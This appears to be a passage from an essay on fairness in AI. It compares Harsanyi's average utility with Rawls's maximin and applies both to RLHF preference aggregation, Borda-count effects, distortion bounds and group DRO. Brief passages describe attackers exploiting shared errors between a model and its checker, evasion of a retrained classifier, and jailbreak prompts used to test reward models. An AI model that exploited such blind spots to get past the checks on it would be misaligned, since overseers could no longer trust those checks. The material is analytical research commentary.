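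This exclusion wasn't equally shared. Among post-trained models, it ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups defined by race, sex and age, mainly because of age. Post-training had made the models 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants, and the shift appeared in eight of the ten. Nobody was attacking the models or trying to exclude older workers. Ten developers had optimized for similar things, and the same people lost out. (Some of the shared rejections were probably sensible, since the applicants differed in their skills.)

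A deliberate search can also lead to people who are already badly served. A fraudster who tries his messages in several languages will settle on the one the bank's filter handles worst. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often make the same mistakes. When developers use one model to check another, a search for high scores can exploit any mistakes the two share.

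Neither reason applies to a translation app that garbles one sentence in a million, with no attacker causing the errors and no pattern in which users get them. The company can learn most of what it needs to know by multiplying the failure rate by the number of sentences and the average harm per mistake.

### What each explanation implies

If a search causes the failures, developers can correct the score, limit what the system can do, or test it with a search at least as strong as the one it will face. If the cause is structural, they can collect more data from people the system serves badly, change what it predicts, or ensure that someone rejected by one system has another way to gain access. More data in the minority language would improve service for the bank's customers, but a fraudster needs only one wording that still works. Blocking that wording would not help a customer whose ordinary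 messages the software misreads.

Using many different systems is a good remedy for outcome homogenization, because an applicant needs only one job. Its value against attackers is less clear. Suppose a trick has a 10% chance of working on each of ten banks. If the banks use different software and their weaknesses are independent, an attacker who tries all ten has a 65% chance of getting into at least one. If they all use the same software, the attacker has a 10% chance of getting into all ten and otherwise gets into none. The expected number of break-ins is one in both cases. Different software is therefore safer if the main fear is every bank failing at once, but worse if a single break-in would be a disaster.

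The remedies can conflict. Giving more weight to high-loss cases can help a minority nobody has identified, but Hashimoto and colleagues warn that an attacker can plant bad examples that look just like such a minority. They left open whether one training method could both protect the minority and resist the planted examples.

An experiment can show whether failures come from search or from scale. Developers can keep the number of uses fixed and let the agent, or a hired attacker, examine more options before each one. If the share of harmful results rises, the search is responsible. If the share stays the same and the number of failures grows only with use, the cause is scale. Observing what happens after a repair also helps, because an attacker will look for another way in, as Redwood's contractors did with the retrained classifier.

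To detect a structural cause, researchers need to follow the same people across several systems, in ordinary cases without an attacker, and check whether the systems fail the same people more often than they would if their failures were independent. Few researchers can do this, because an employer normally sees only its own applicants. Researchers also need to know which rejections were mistakes. If qualified people are rejected everywhere more often than expected by chance, and nobody is searching for ways to exclude them, the fairness researchers' explanation of structural disadvantage is better.

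## Average utility or the worst-off person: Harsanyi and Rawls

Even when we know why a system fails certain people, we still have to decide how much their losses should count against other people's gains. Switching the bank from model A to model B, for instance, would have helped minority-language customers but left everyone else worse off. The best-known modern argument about tradeoffs like this is between the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls. Both imagined a person choosing between societies from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which position would be hers. Harsanyi concluded that she would choose the society with the highest average utility, while Rawls thought she would choose the one where the worst-off position is as good as possible.

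A hypothetical society of three people shows how much these answers can differ. The figures are utilities, which measure how good each person's life is for that person.

| | Ann | Bob | Cal | Average | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 100 | 100 | 10 | **70** | 10 |
| Policy Y | 50 | 50 | 11 | 37 | **11** |

Replacing policy X with policy Y takes 50 from Ann and 50 from Bob and gives 1 to Cal. The average falls by nearly half, so Harsanyi's rule favours X. Maximin favours Y, because Cal is the worst-off person under both policies and Y is slightly better for him. (This isn't levelling down, since Cal does gain something.)

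### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi introduced his impartial observer in a two-page article, *Cardinal utility in welfare economics and in the theory of risk-taking* (1953), and restated the idea in a review of Rawls, *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975). A wealthy man who prefers capitalism because he would be a minor official under socialism is only expressing a personal preference. In Harsanyi's view, he makes a moral judgment if he chooses as though he had the same chance, 1/n, of taking each of the n places in society. His expected utility is then

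$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i$$

which is the society's average utility. Under policy X he has one chance in three of being each person, so he expects 70.

The observer has to handle risk rationally, and for this Harsanyi relied on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. Anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if she gave each outcome a utility and chose the gamble with the highest expected utility. One condition is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Her choices among gambles also reveal her utilities. If a woman is indifferent between a guaranteed week in Wales and a gamble with a 70% chance of a week in Peru and a 30% chance of staying at home, then Wales has a utility of 0.7 on a scale where staying at home is 0 and Peru is 1.

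The observer must also compare one person's utility with another's. She has to imagine having Cal's tastes as well as his income, just as someone deciding whether to serve a lot of fish in a student dormitory has to ask whether the students like fish. Harsanyi thought such comparisons were possible in principle because the same basic psychological laws govern everyone's preferences, but he accepted that in practice they often contain large errors. Rawls objected that an observer who might turn out to have anybody's aims has no aims of her own by which to judge the results.

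### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi gave a separate argument, which doesn't need a veil, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences among gambles meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
2. Society's preferences, or those of whoever judges on its behalf, meet the same conditions.
3. If every person is indifferent between two gambles, society is indifferent too.

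The conclusion is that society's utility W must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant:

$$W=\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_iu_i+b$$

If society also prefers any gamble that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, the weights can all be positive.

The proof compares gambles between which everyone is indifferent. Suppose Ann and Bob both start at a utility of 0, which society values at 0, and that giving 10 to either one alone is worth 10 to society. If a coin toss decides which of them gets 10, each has an expected utility of 5, and society's expected utility is 10. If the coin toss instead gives 10 to both or to neither, each again has an expected utility of 5. Both are therefore indifferent between the two gambles, and by the third premise society must value them equally. Half the value of "both get 10" must then be 10, so the whole value is 20.

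So society can't add a bonus for equality or subtract a penalty for inequality. The general proof repeats this reasoning for other utilities and probabilities. By the third premise, W depends only on the list of individual utilities. The value of a mixture of two prospects must also be the average of their values, weighted by the proportions in the mixture. Only a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant meets both conditions.

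The theorem does not determine the weights. Society could count Ann's utility ten times as heavily as Cal's without violating any of the premises. Harsanyi also needs a common scale for different people's utilities and a reason to weight everyone equally to get from a weighted sum to the ordinary average.

### Rawls's difference principle

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls's parties choose principles for their whole society from behind the veil. They first choose equal basic liberties, which they won't trade for money, and fair equality of opportunity. The difference principle then allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. An entrepreneur may earn far more than an unskilled worker if lowering her prospects would lower the worker's too. Rawls measures people's positions by primary goods, such as rights, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect,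 which he assumes people want whatever their other aims. He needs far fewer comparisons between people than Harsanyi's observer, because he mostly has to know who has the least of these goods.

Rawls didn't think maximin was a sensible rule for most choices, but he argued that it suits the choice behind the veil, which he calls the original position, because that choice is so unusual. The parties have no basis for estimating their chances of landing in any particular position. His principles guarantee them a satisfactory minimum, and they have little to gain by gambling for more. They could also lose a great deal by choosing to maximize average utility, because the average might be highest in a society that keeps some people in serfdom.

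Rawls's numerical example gives no reason to follow maximin when it conflicts with the average. It compares three options, each with an outcome that depends on which of three circumstances holds. The first brings a loss of $700 or a gain of $800 or $1,200, the second a loss of $800 or a gain of $700 or $1,400, and the third a gain of $500, $600 or $800. Maximin favours the third, which can't lose money. But if the circumstances are equally likely, the third also has the highest average gain, $633 against $433 for each of the others.

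Rawls has a better argument, which he calls the strains of commitment. The parties' agreement is final, so they must be able to keep it even if they end up in the worst position. Someone who gambled on average utility and found herself a serf would have to accept a lifelong loss of freedom for other people's larger gains. Rawls doubted that anyone could promise this in good faith. A utilitarian can reply that policy Y also strains Ann and Bob, who give up half of what they could have had so that Cal can gain one unit. But they would still be much better off than Cal, and Rawls was mostly concerned about losses that people find intolerable.

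In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls called the difference principle and the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty "two very different things", and he now offered reasons for the principle that don't rely on the rule. Showing that maximin is a foolish rule for choice under uncertainty therefore doesn't refute the difference principle, although it weakens the case Rawls had made for it in 1971.

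### Harsanyi's counterexamples

Harsanyi showed that maximin is a foolish rule for taking risks. Suppose a man has two job offers, a dull, badly paid one in New York and an excellent one in Chicago. He would have to fly to Chicago, and the plane might crash. Maximin compares only the worst possible outcomes, so he must take the New York job, however small the danger and however much he prefers the other one. For the same reason, he could not cross a street if a car might hit him.

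Harsanyi denied that the parties could avoid using probabilities. If you offer someone either $100 if a candidate wins or $100 if he loses, her choice shows whether she treats his chances as better or worse than even. Someone who follows maximin behind the veil behaves as if she were almost certain to be the worst-off person in society, a strange expectation in a country of millions.

Harsanyi added that the equal chances can express the moral principle that everybody's interests deserve the same weight, rather than an estimate. On that reading, Rawls's complaint about missing evidence no longer applies. But the argument then starts from a moral view that is already close to utilitarianism, and someone who thinks the worst-off have a stronger claim has no reason to accept it.

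Harsanyi also gave counterexamples to the difference principle. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi thought the difference principle required treating the cancer patient, who is less fortunate. This isn't obvious, because whichever patient goes untreated dies now. If their lives have gone equally well so far, the worst result is the same either way. The tie-breaking version of the principle then compares the next-worst position and favours treating the healthy patient.

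Harsanyi's education example is harder for Rawls to answer. A society can spend its surplus on teaching higher mathematics to a gifted person who longs to study it, or on training a severely disabled person who might at best learn to tie his shoelaces. The disabled person is worse off whichever way the surplus is spent, so the difference principle favours his training, however little he gains. In a more extreme version, the society has to deny higher education to some of its most brilliant students to pay for a treatment that helps one disabled person very slightly.

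Rawls answered in 1974 that "maximin is a macro not a micro principle", meant for a society's basic institutions, not for how a doctor treats patients or a university treats students. Harsanyi called this defence "singularly inept". A health service must decide whether to give hundreds of thousands of patients care according to how much they would benefit or how sick they are, and he asked at exactly what number of people morality was supposed to change.

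This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the number of people matters, but Rawls can say that his distinction is about what the principle is used to judge, which is a society's whole system of property, taxes and opportunities. The standard is the prospects of those with the fewest primary goods, and a rich cancer patient isn't one of them. But the theory then gives little guidance about illness and disability, where the choices are often hardest.

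Rawls had also considered cases like policies X and Y. He agreed it would be extraordinary if the justice of giving the better-off another billion dollars depended on whether the poorest gained or lost a penny. But he thought real societies don't face such choices. He expected that, in a society with equal liberties and open careers, improving the prospects of the better-off would, up to a point, also improve those of the worst-off. This is an economic claim, and it could be false. Harsanyi quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who thought the two rules would have similar results in practice but that maximin would be unacceptable in any world where they differed much. Harsanyi believed they do differ in some important cases. He still recommended maximin as an approximation in studies of income tax, because it requires less information about people's utilities.

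### Objections to the aggregation theorem

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise of Harsanyi's theorem, that society's preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Suppose that Ann and Bob need the same kidney equally badly, and that giving it to either would be equally good. The conditions then imply that tossing a coin is no better than giving the kidney to Ann. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance. He accepted the conditions for a person's own choices but not for society's.

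A defender of Harsanyi can say that losing a coin toss is a better outcome for Bob than never having had a chance, so his utilities should include the difference. This keeps the premise intact, but somebody then has to decide how much weight to give unfairness before adding up the utilities, and the theorem provides no way to choose that weight.

The economist Amartya Sen raised a different problem, which John Weymark developed in "A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism" (1991). Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities represent a person's preferences among gambles and may not measure how well her life goes. Suppose welfare can be measured separately and everyone is indifferent between a certain welfare of 25 and an even chance of 0 or 100. These preferences fit a utility equal to the square root of welfare, because √25 = 5 is halfway between √0 = 0 and √100 = 10.

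The theorem holds for these utilities, so society should add up the square roots of people's welfare. It would be indifferent between giving two people a welfare of 25 each and giving one person 0 and the other 100, since the square roots add up to 10 in both cases. But total welfare is twice as high in the unequal case. A society that follows Harsanyi's premises may therefore give extra weight to the welfare of badly off people, which utilitarians reject.

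Harsanyi had already argued that these utilities do measure something morally important. If a man pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, Harsanyi infers that getting $1,000 matters to him at least a thousand times as much as losing $5. That may be true of a man who badly needs $1,000, but another might buy the same ticket because he likes long shots, and his choice would imply the same utilities. The theorem can't show that attitudes to risk reveal only how much people care about the outcomes, so Harsanyi needs a separate argument for that.

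### Between the average and the minimum

Adding up square roots is one version of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. A whole family of versions uses the formula

$$\sum_i \frac{u_i^{\,1-r}}{1-r}$$

Here u is a person's welfare, which must be above zero, and r sets how much priority the badly off receive. (When r is 1, the formula is undefined, so the logarithm of u replaces it.) When r is 0, the result is the ordinary total, which ranks policies in the same order as the average if the population is fixed. The table applies the formula to policies X and Y, treating their utilities as welfare. The last column shows how much more a tiny gain counts for someone at 10 than for someone at 100.

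| r | Policy X | Policy Y | Better policy | Extra weight at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 210 | 111 | X | none |
| 2 | −0.120 | −0.131 | X | 100 times |
| 3 | −0.0051 | −0.0045 | Y | 1,000 times |

The higher number is better, even when both are negative. At r = 2, Cal's gain from 10 to 11 is worth 1/10 − 1/11, or about 0.009, while Ann and Bob's losses together are worth 0.02. X is therefore still better, even though a tiny gain counts a hundred times as much for Cal as for either of them. Y becomes better when r rises above about 2.4. As r keeps rising, the worst-off person's welfare determines the result of more and more comparisons, and maximin is the limit. Harsanyi's average and Rawls's minimum are thus the two ends of one scale, so someone who rejects one need not accept the other.

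*Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* describes a similar standoff. It finds the argument for maximin unconvincing but concludes that simple addition is only one of many functions that the correct morality might require us to maximize.

The formula needs a meaningful zero. If everyone's welfare were 100 units higher under both policies, the r = 3 version would rank X higher, because Cal would no longer be badly off in absolute terms. This makes sense if 10 means near-starvation and 110 means a comfortable life, but the dependence on zero is a serious problem if nobody can say where zero lies.

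Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, proposes another compromise, in which a person's weight depends on her rank. Under policy X everyone has at least 10, and two-thirds of the people have a further 90. An average gives that further benefit a weight of two-thirds, so X is worth 10 + 60 = 70. A more cautious person might square that weight to four-ninths, so that X is worth 10 + 40 = 50. By the same rule Y is worth about 28. Maximin gives no weight to benefits that some people miss. Y beats X only if the weight on benefits for the top two-thirds is below 1/51, or about 2%, so even very cautious people could prefer X. Adding 100 to everybody's welfare wouldn't change the ranking, because Cal would still come last.

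Buchak argues that people can reasonably differ in how much they care about worse possibilities, even when they agree on all the utilities and probabilities. Expected-utility theorists would call the cautious person irrational. Buchak keeps Harsanyi's assumption of an equal chance of being anyone but drops his rule of maximizing expected utility.

To work out how cautious the person behind the veil should be, Buchak starts from how people choose for others. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder. Heat will help a lot if he has a muscle spasm but cause intense pain if he has pulled a muscle, while ice can do little harm in either case. If the two injuries are equally likely and nobody knows his attitude to risk, Buchak thinks we should choose ice for him, even if we would risk heat on our own shoulders. Learning that most people would take the risk doesn't change this. But if a pulled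 muscle were extremely unlikely, heat would be the better choice.

Buchak's rule is to use the most cautious attitude to risk that is still reasonable. Behind the veil of ignorance, this gives more weight to relatively badly off people without ignoring everyone else. She accepts that nobody can draw a precise line between reasonable and unreasonable caution, so the rule excludes average utility and maximin more clearly than it picks a point between them.

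### What people chose in the laboratory

Rawls made predictions that researchers could at least partly test. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, asked small groups to agree on a principle for distributing income under conditions resembling his original position. Participants didn't know which income class they would end up in. If Rawls was right, each group would agree unanimously and would choose to maximize the lowest income.

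The groups agreed, but they overwhelmingly preferred to maximize average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Frohlich and colleagues concluded that people wanted to weigh how the worst-off fared against what everyone else could expect to gain. Later experiments with other designs have also found little support for the difference principle.

Participants in an experiment risk only a modest payment, so the experiments leave out the intolerable losses, such as becoming a serf, that much of Rawls's argument depends on. A popular principle can also be unjust. But the results are evidence against the claim that ordinary people who don't know their own position will care only about the lowest one.

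The choice between policies X and Y depends on where the floor is set. If the floor is 10, both policies are acceptable and X is better because its average is higher, but if the floor is 11, only Y is acceptable, even though Ann and Bob get 100 fewer units in total than under X. A group that likes the idea of a floor still has to choose its level, and it can't do so sensibly without knowing what life is like at 10 and at 11.

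Several of Rawls's reasons support a guaranteed minimum at least as well as the difference principle. People who care little about gains above a satisfactory minimum have a strong reason to secure that minimum, but much less reason to keep raising it however much everyone else loses. In his 1995 introduction to the paperback edition of *Political Liberalism*, Rawls still considered his own view the most reasonable, but he accepted that a liberal could reasonably replace the difference principle with one that improves general well-being while guaranteeing everyone adequate means.

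## Averaging and maximin in training language models on human preferences

Developers who train a language model on people's opinions have to combine those opinions somehow, so they face the same choice between the average and the worst-off. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works like this:

1. Annotators, the people who judge the model's output, see two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
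2. Developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score, to all the annotators' choices together.
3. They train the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Developers usually assume that the chance of an annotator choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores r:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

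This is the Bradley–Terry model. It has one score per answer, so it treats the annotators as noisy copies of a single person.

Suppose 80% of annotators always prefer long answers and 20% always prefer short ones. The formula fits their choices exactly if long answers score ln 4, or about 1.39, more than short ones. The minority still affects the scores, since the gap would be larger without it, but its influence can disappear when the developers train the language model to score well. If the original model wrote long and short answers equally often, training makes long ones 4^(1/λ) times as common as short ones, where λ is the weight of the penalty. The ratio is four to one with λ = 1 but about a million to one with λ = 0.1, so people who prefer short answers would almost never get one.

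The reward model can also predict the minority's preferences poorly. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model correctly predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times as large as the other, it correctly predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

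### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

One might expect pooled scores to follow the majority, or to show how much people like each answer on average. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that in general they do neither. The reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that gives each candidate points for its position on every ballot. (The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score.)

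For example, suppose 60 annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. With two points for a first place and one for a second, A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40. B wins, even though most annotators prefer A to B and A would have won without C as an option. A's supporters could make A win by lying. If they claim to prefer C to B, A keeps its 120 points while C gets 100 and B gets 80. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

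A Borda count also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, a company trains a chatbot to advise college applicants, and perhaps 80% of its users come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If reading about the grant lowers a rich student's utility by 1 and raises a poor student's by 50, mentioning it raises average utility by 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2. Mentioning the grant is therefore better under both Harsanyi's average and Rawls's maximin, but the pooled comparisons rank leaving it out higher.

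Pooling ranks answers by average utility in some cases, such as when people's tastes differ only by random amounts that follow the same distribution for every answer. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone.

### How much average utility is lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average utility a training method can lose. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, for the population on which it does worst. A distortion of 3 means that some population could get only a third of the average utility it might have had.

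In their model, utilities run from 0 to 1, and each person chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with her own utilities multiplied by a number β in place of the scores. The larger β is, the more reliably she picks the answer she prefers. If each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

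This is about 1.08 when β is 1 and about 2.5 when β is 5, however many people take part.

For example, suppose that β = 5 and that 20% of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. When comparing A with another answer, someone in the minority chooses A 99% of the time, and someone in the majority chooses it 38% of the time. A therefore wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, as do all the other answers, and a slightly smaller minority would make it exactly half. The results don't distinguish A from the other answers, even though its average utility is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08. More consistent annotators make this problem worse, because someone who always picks the answer she slightly prefers makes the same choices as someone who cares a great deal.

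Gölz and colleagues found that one existing method, Nash learning from human feedback, always achieves the lowest possible distortion. It has no reward model and searches for a mix of answers that would win at least half of its comparisons against any other mix. When β is large, RLHF's distortion is about twice as high or more, even without a penalty for moving away from the original model. With a limit on that movement, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. In one of their examples, developers mostly compare two answers with a third that the trained model can hardly ever use, because it has to stay close to the original. The reward model fits those comparisons well but gets the order of the first two answers wrong, and the trained model has to choose between those two.

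They point out that Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes, uses the same kind of pooled scores. Its top model could in theory be much less useful on average than one ranked below it.

A bound on distortion is a worst-case guarantee about average utility. The proofs use invented populations, so the bounds don't show how badly any real chatbot performs. Low distortion also doesn't protect minorities. If 80% of people prefer long answers and everyone cares equally, always writing long answers gives the highest average utility, and Nash learning produces that policy.

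### Training for the least satisfied group

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed maximin instead. They fit a separate reward model r_u for each group u and train the language model π to do as well as possible for the least satisfied group:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_u(y)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here y is an answer, and the KL term measures how far π has moved from the original model, π_ref. Developers may not know which group each annotator belongs to, so the method assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts her choices, refits the reward models, and repeats both steps.

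In a small experiment with GPT-2, an early language model, 80% of the simulated feedback favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while maximin training produced reviews that were both positive and short. The researchers then trained a larger model, Tulu2-7B, on three datasets with two simulated groups each. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's.

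| Dataset | Group | One reward model, groups 10 to 1 | One reward model, equal groups | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 55.1% | 56.0% | 57.5% |
| 1 | B | **45.1%** | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | A | 54.0% | 53.7% | 54.5% |
| 2 | B | **46.0%** | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| 3 | A | 56.0% | 55.9% | 57.8% |
| 3 | B | **45.0%** | 52.6% | 55.6% |

Maximin did much better for group B than the reward model trained on ten times as many annotators from group A as from group B. But the maximin version was trained on groups of equal size, so the middle column is the fairer comparison, and it shows a gain for group B of only 2 to 8 percentage points. With 50 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 7 points.

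Group A didn't lose anything under maximin in these tests, perhaps because one answer could often please both groups. When preferences directly conflict, helping one group means giving the other less of what it wants. If 80% of people want long answers and 20% want short ones, giving only long answers satisfies 80% of people. Maximin makes half the answers long and half short for everyone, so on average only 50% of people get the kind they want.

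Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, trained the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Their method is a form of group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with high losses. They tested it by training a small model, Gemma-2B, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan to prefer each country's most popular answer over another answer. Compared with ordinary training, the method lowered the highest loss among the countries and raised the lowest accuracy.

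However, Ramesh and colleagues' method adds a description of the group to the prompt, so the model can give Japan one answer and Egypt another. Maximin then only determines which country's opinions get the most weight in training, and the countries don't have to share a compromise answer. The loss measures how well the model predicts a group's choices, so a group with unpredictable opinions can get extra weight even if no model could serve it better. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that maximin may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they suggest blending it with the ordinary objective.

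### What people chose for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, tested which rule people would choose for an AI assistant. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and kept 2,101 after exclusions. Each participant played a tree-harvesting game in a group of four, in which the other three players were actually bots. Some positions in the game were much better than others. Participants chose whether the assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players who already had good positions. Some participants knew their own position when they chose, while others chose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their position.

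In four of the studies, people behind the veil were significantly more likely to choose helping the worst-off. In the two largest, with about 890 participants each, the veil multiplied the odds of this choice by 2.6 and 2.2. If 40% of people made this choice without the veil, multiplying the odds by 2.6 would raise that to about 63%.

The researchers then gave participants new positions and asked them to choose again. In one of the large studies, 66% of those who had chosen to help the worst-off from behind the veil repeated that choice when it went against their interests, compared with 30% of those who had known their position the first time. In the first study, how often people mentioned fairness explained 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk explained 6.5%. This is evidence against the idea that people's choices behind a veil reflect only their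 aversion to risk.

The veil had no significant effect when the researchers replaced the descriptions of the two rules with "Principle A" and "Principle B", though that study had only 235 participants. The researchers also acknowledged in PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023) that they had tested only one harvesting scenario and that results might differ in other cultures.

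A bigger limitation is that participants in the game had only two options. Groups in Frohlich and colleagues' experiments mostly preferred a third option, a high average with a guaranteed minimum. The game's participants also all wanted more trees, whereas annotators disagree about what a good answer is.

### A veto for people with harmful preferences

Maximin ignores the size of a group, which is dangerous if the group wants something harmful. Suppose 1% of users want help with fraud and the other 99% want the model to refuse. If the model helps with a fraction q of the frauds, the fraudsters get their way a fraction q of the time and everyone else a fraction 1 − q. The lower of these is highest when q is one half, so a maximin model would help with half of the frauds. It would do the same if only one user in a million were a fraudster. Siththaranjan and colleagues likewise warn that catering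 to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Blending maximin with the average partly solves this. If the minimum has weight w and the average has weight 1 − w, the model refuses to help with any fraud as long as w is below about 0.49. The 20% who like short answers get them half the time if w is above 0.375. A weight of 0.45 would therefore protect them without helping the fraudsters, but it would ignore the preferences of a harmless 1%, such as speakers of a rare dialect.

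A better reply is that the fraudsters' victims are the worst-off people in this example, and a method that counts only users' preferences leaves them out. Developers could include the victims' welfare, or rule out harmful answers first and apply maximin to the rest, much as Rawls's parties secure basic liberties before they consider incomes. Both options require someone to decide what counts as harm.

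Judging answers by the low end of their predicted scores can also make a model safer. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which some annotators had been told to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. They then trained a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, and judged answers by the bottom of that range. This cut the figure to 13%, and the model was almost as good at recognizing helpful answers. The method doesn't require knowing which annotators had which instructions.

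### Identifying groups and personalizing answers

Maximin requires groups, and developers often can't identify them. The method of Ramesh and colleagues needs a group label for every comparison. The method of Chakraborty and colleagues needs several choices from each annotator, and in their larger experiments they fixed the number of groups at two. Gölz and colleagues point out that unlabelled users can't be sorted into groups if each makes only one comparison.

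Even when the groups are known, preference comparisons don't show which group is worst off, because adding 10 to all of one group's scores leaves every predicted choice the same but can change which group has the lowest score. Developers therefore have to choose a common starting point, such as each group's satisfaction with the original model.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, avoid this problem by comparing each group's outcome with the best that group could get from any single mix of answers, instead of with other groups' outcomes. Their method learns different mixes for different groups and combines them for people who belong to several groups. For every group at once, it approaches the distortion bound that Gölz and colleagues proved for the whole population. The method needs a number of comparisons that grows only with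 the logarithm of the number of groups, but halving the size of the smallest group roughly doubles the comparisons needed.

They tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. The test covered six overlapping groups, including parents and people who work from home. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group could have had 28% more welfare from its own best mix. The figure was 8% with personalized mixes and 12% with all four coffees served equally at random. So the method with the best guarantee for the population's average left its worst-served group further from its ideal than serving coffees at random did. Personalization also helped in a second test, where a language model playing different characters rated answers to "Why is the sky blue?"

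If a model can give each person the answer she prefers, developers don't have to choose between people who like short answers and people who like long ones. A chatbot could ask an applicant whether she might qualify for a Pell Grant and mention the grant only if she might. But Brodkey and colleagues' method works only if developers list the groups in advance and can tell which of them a user belongs to, so a company may need to know a lot about its users.

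Personalization also doesn't help when an answer affects someone other than the reader. A fully personalized model would help the fraudsters every time instead of half the time, unless developers ruled that out separately. A model that writes one public notice for a whole town, or ranks the applicants for a single job, can't give every group its own version.

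## Training for the group that does worst

When one model has to serve everybody, its developers can still decide whose errors count most in training. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization) gives the most weight to whichever listed group the model currently serves worst. It solves

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g\in G}\ L_g(\theta) $$

Here θ stands for the model and L_g is its average loss within group g.

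Sagawa and colleagues derived this objective from the worst mix of groups that a model could face after release. If group g makes up a share q_g of the mix, the expected loss is the sum of q_g L_g over all groups. The shares can't be negative and must add up to 1, so with three groups the possible mixes form a triangle whose corners are the mixes with only one group.

Suppose the three groups have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Replacing 1% of the cases with cases from the third group adds 0.007 to the expected loss if they came from the first group and 0.004 if they came from the second. An opponent who wanted the highest possible loss would go on replacing cases until only the third group was left. The same is true of any linear function on a triangle, whose maximum always lies at a corner. Group DRO is therefore equivalent to

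$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

### Two steps of the algorithm

This version of the objective suggests a way to train, because it has two sets of numbers that pull against each other. The training algorithm changes the model to lower the loss and changes the weights q to raise it. Sagawa and colleagues start with equal weights and repeat three steps:

1. Pick a group at random, with the same chance for each group, and then pick a random training example from it.
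2. Multiply that group's weight by e^(η_q ℓ), where ℓ is the model's loss on the example and η_q is a small constant. Then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the model to lower its loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta_\theta\, q_g\,\nabla\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η_θ sets the size of the adjustment. The weight of a group with high losses grows by multiplication, like a debt with compound interest.

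In another version of the example of the app that reads text aloud, the loss is the squared distance between the app's speed θ and the speed each user wants. This time 90% of users want −1 and 10% want 1, so ordinary training sets θ to their average, −0.8. The table shows two steps of group DRO starting from that speed, with both constants set to 0.1. The first user sampled happens to be in the minority and the second in the majority.

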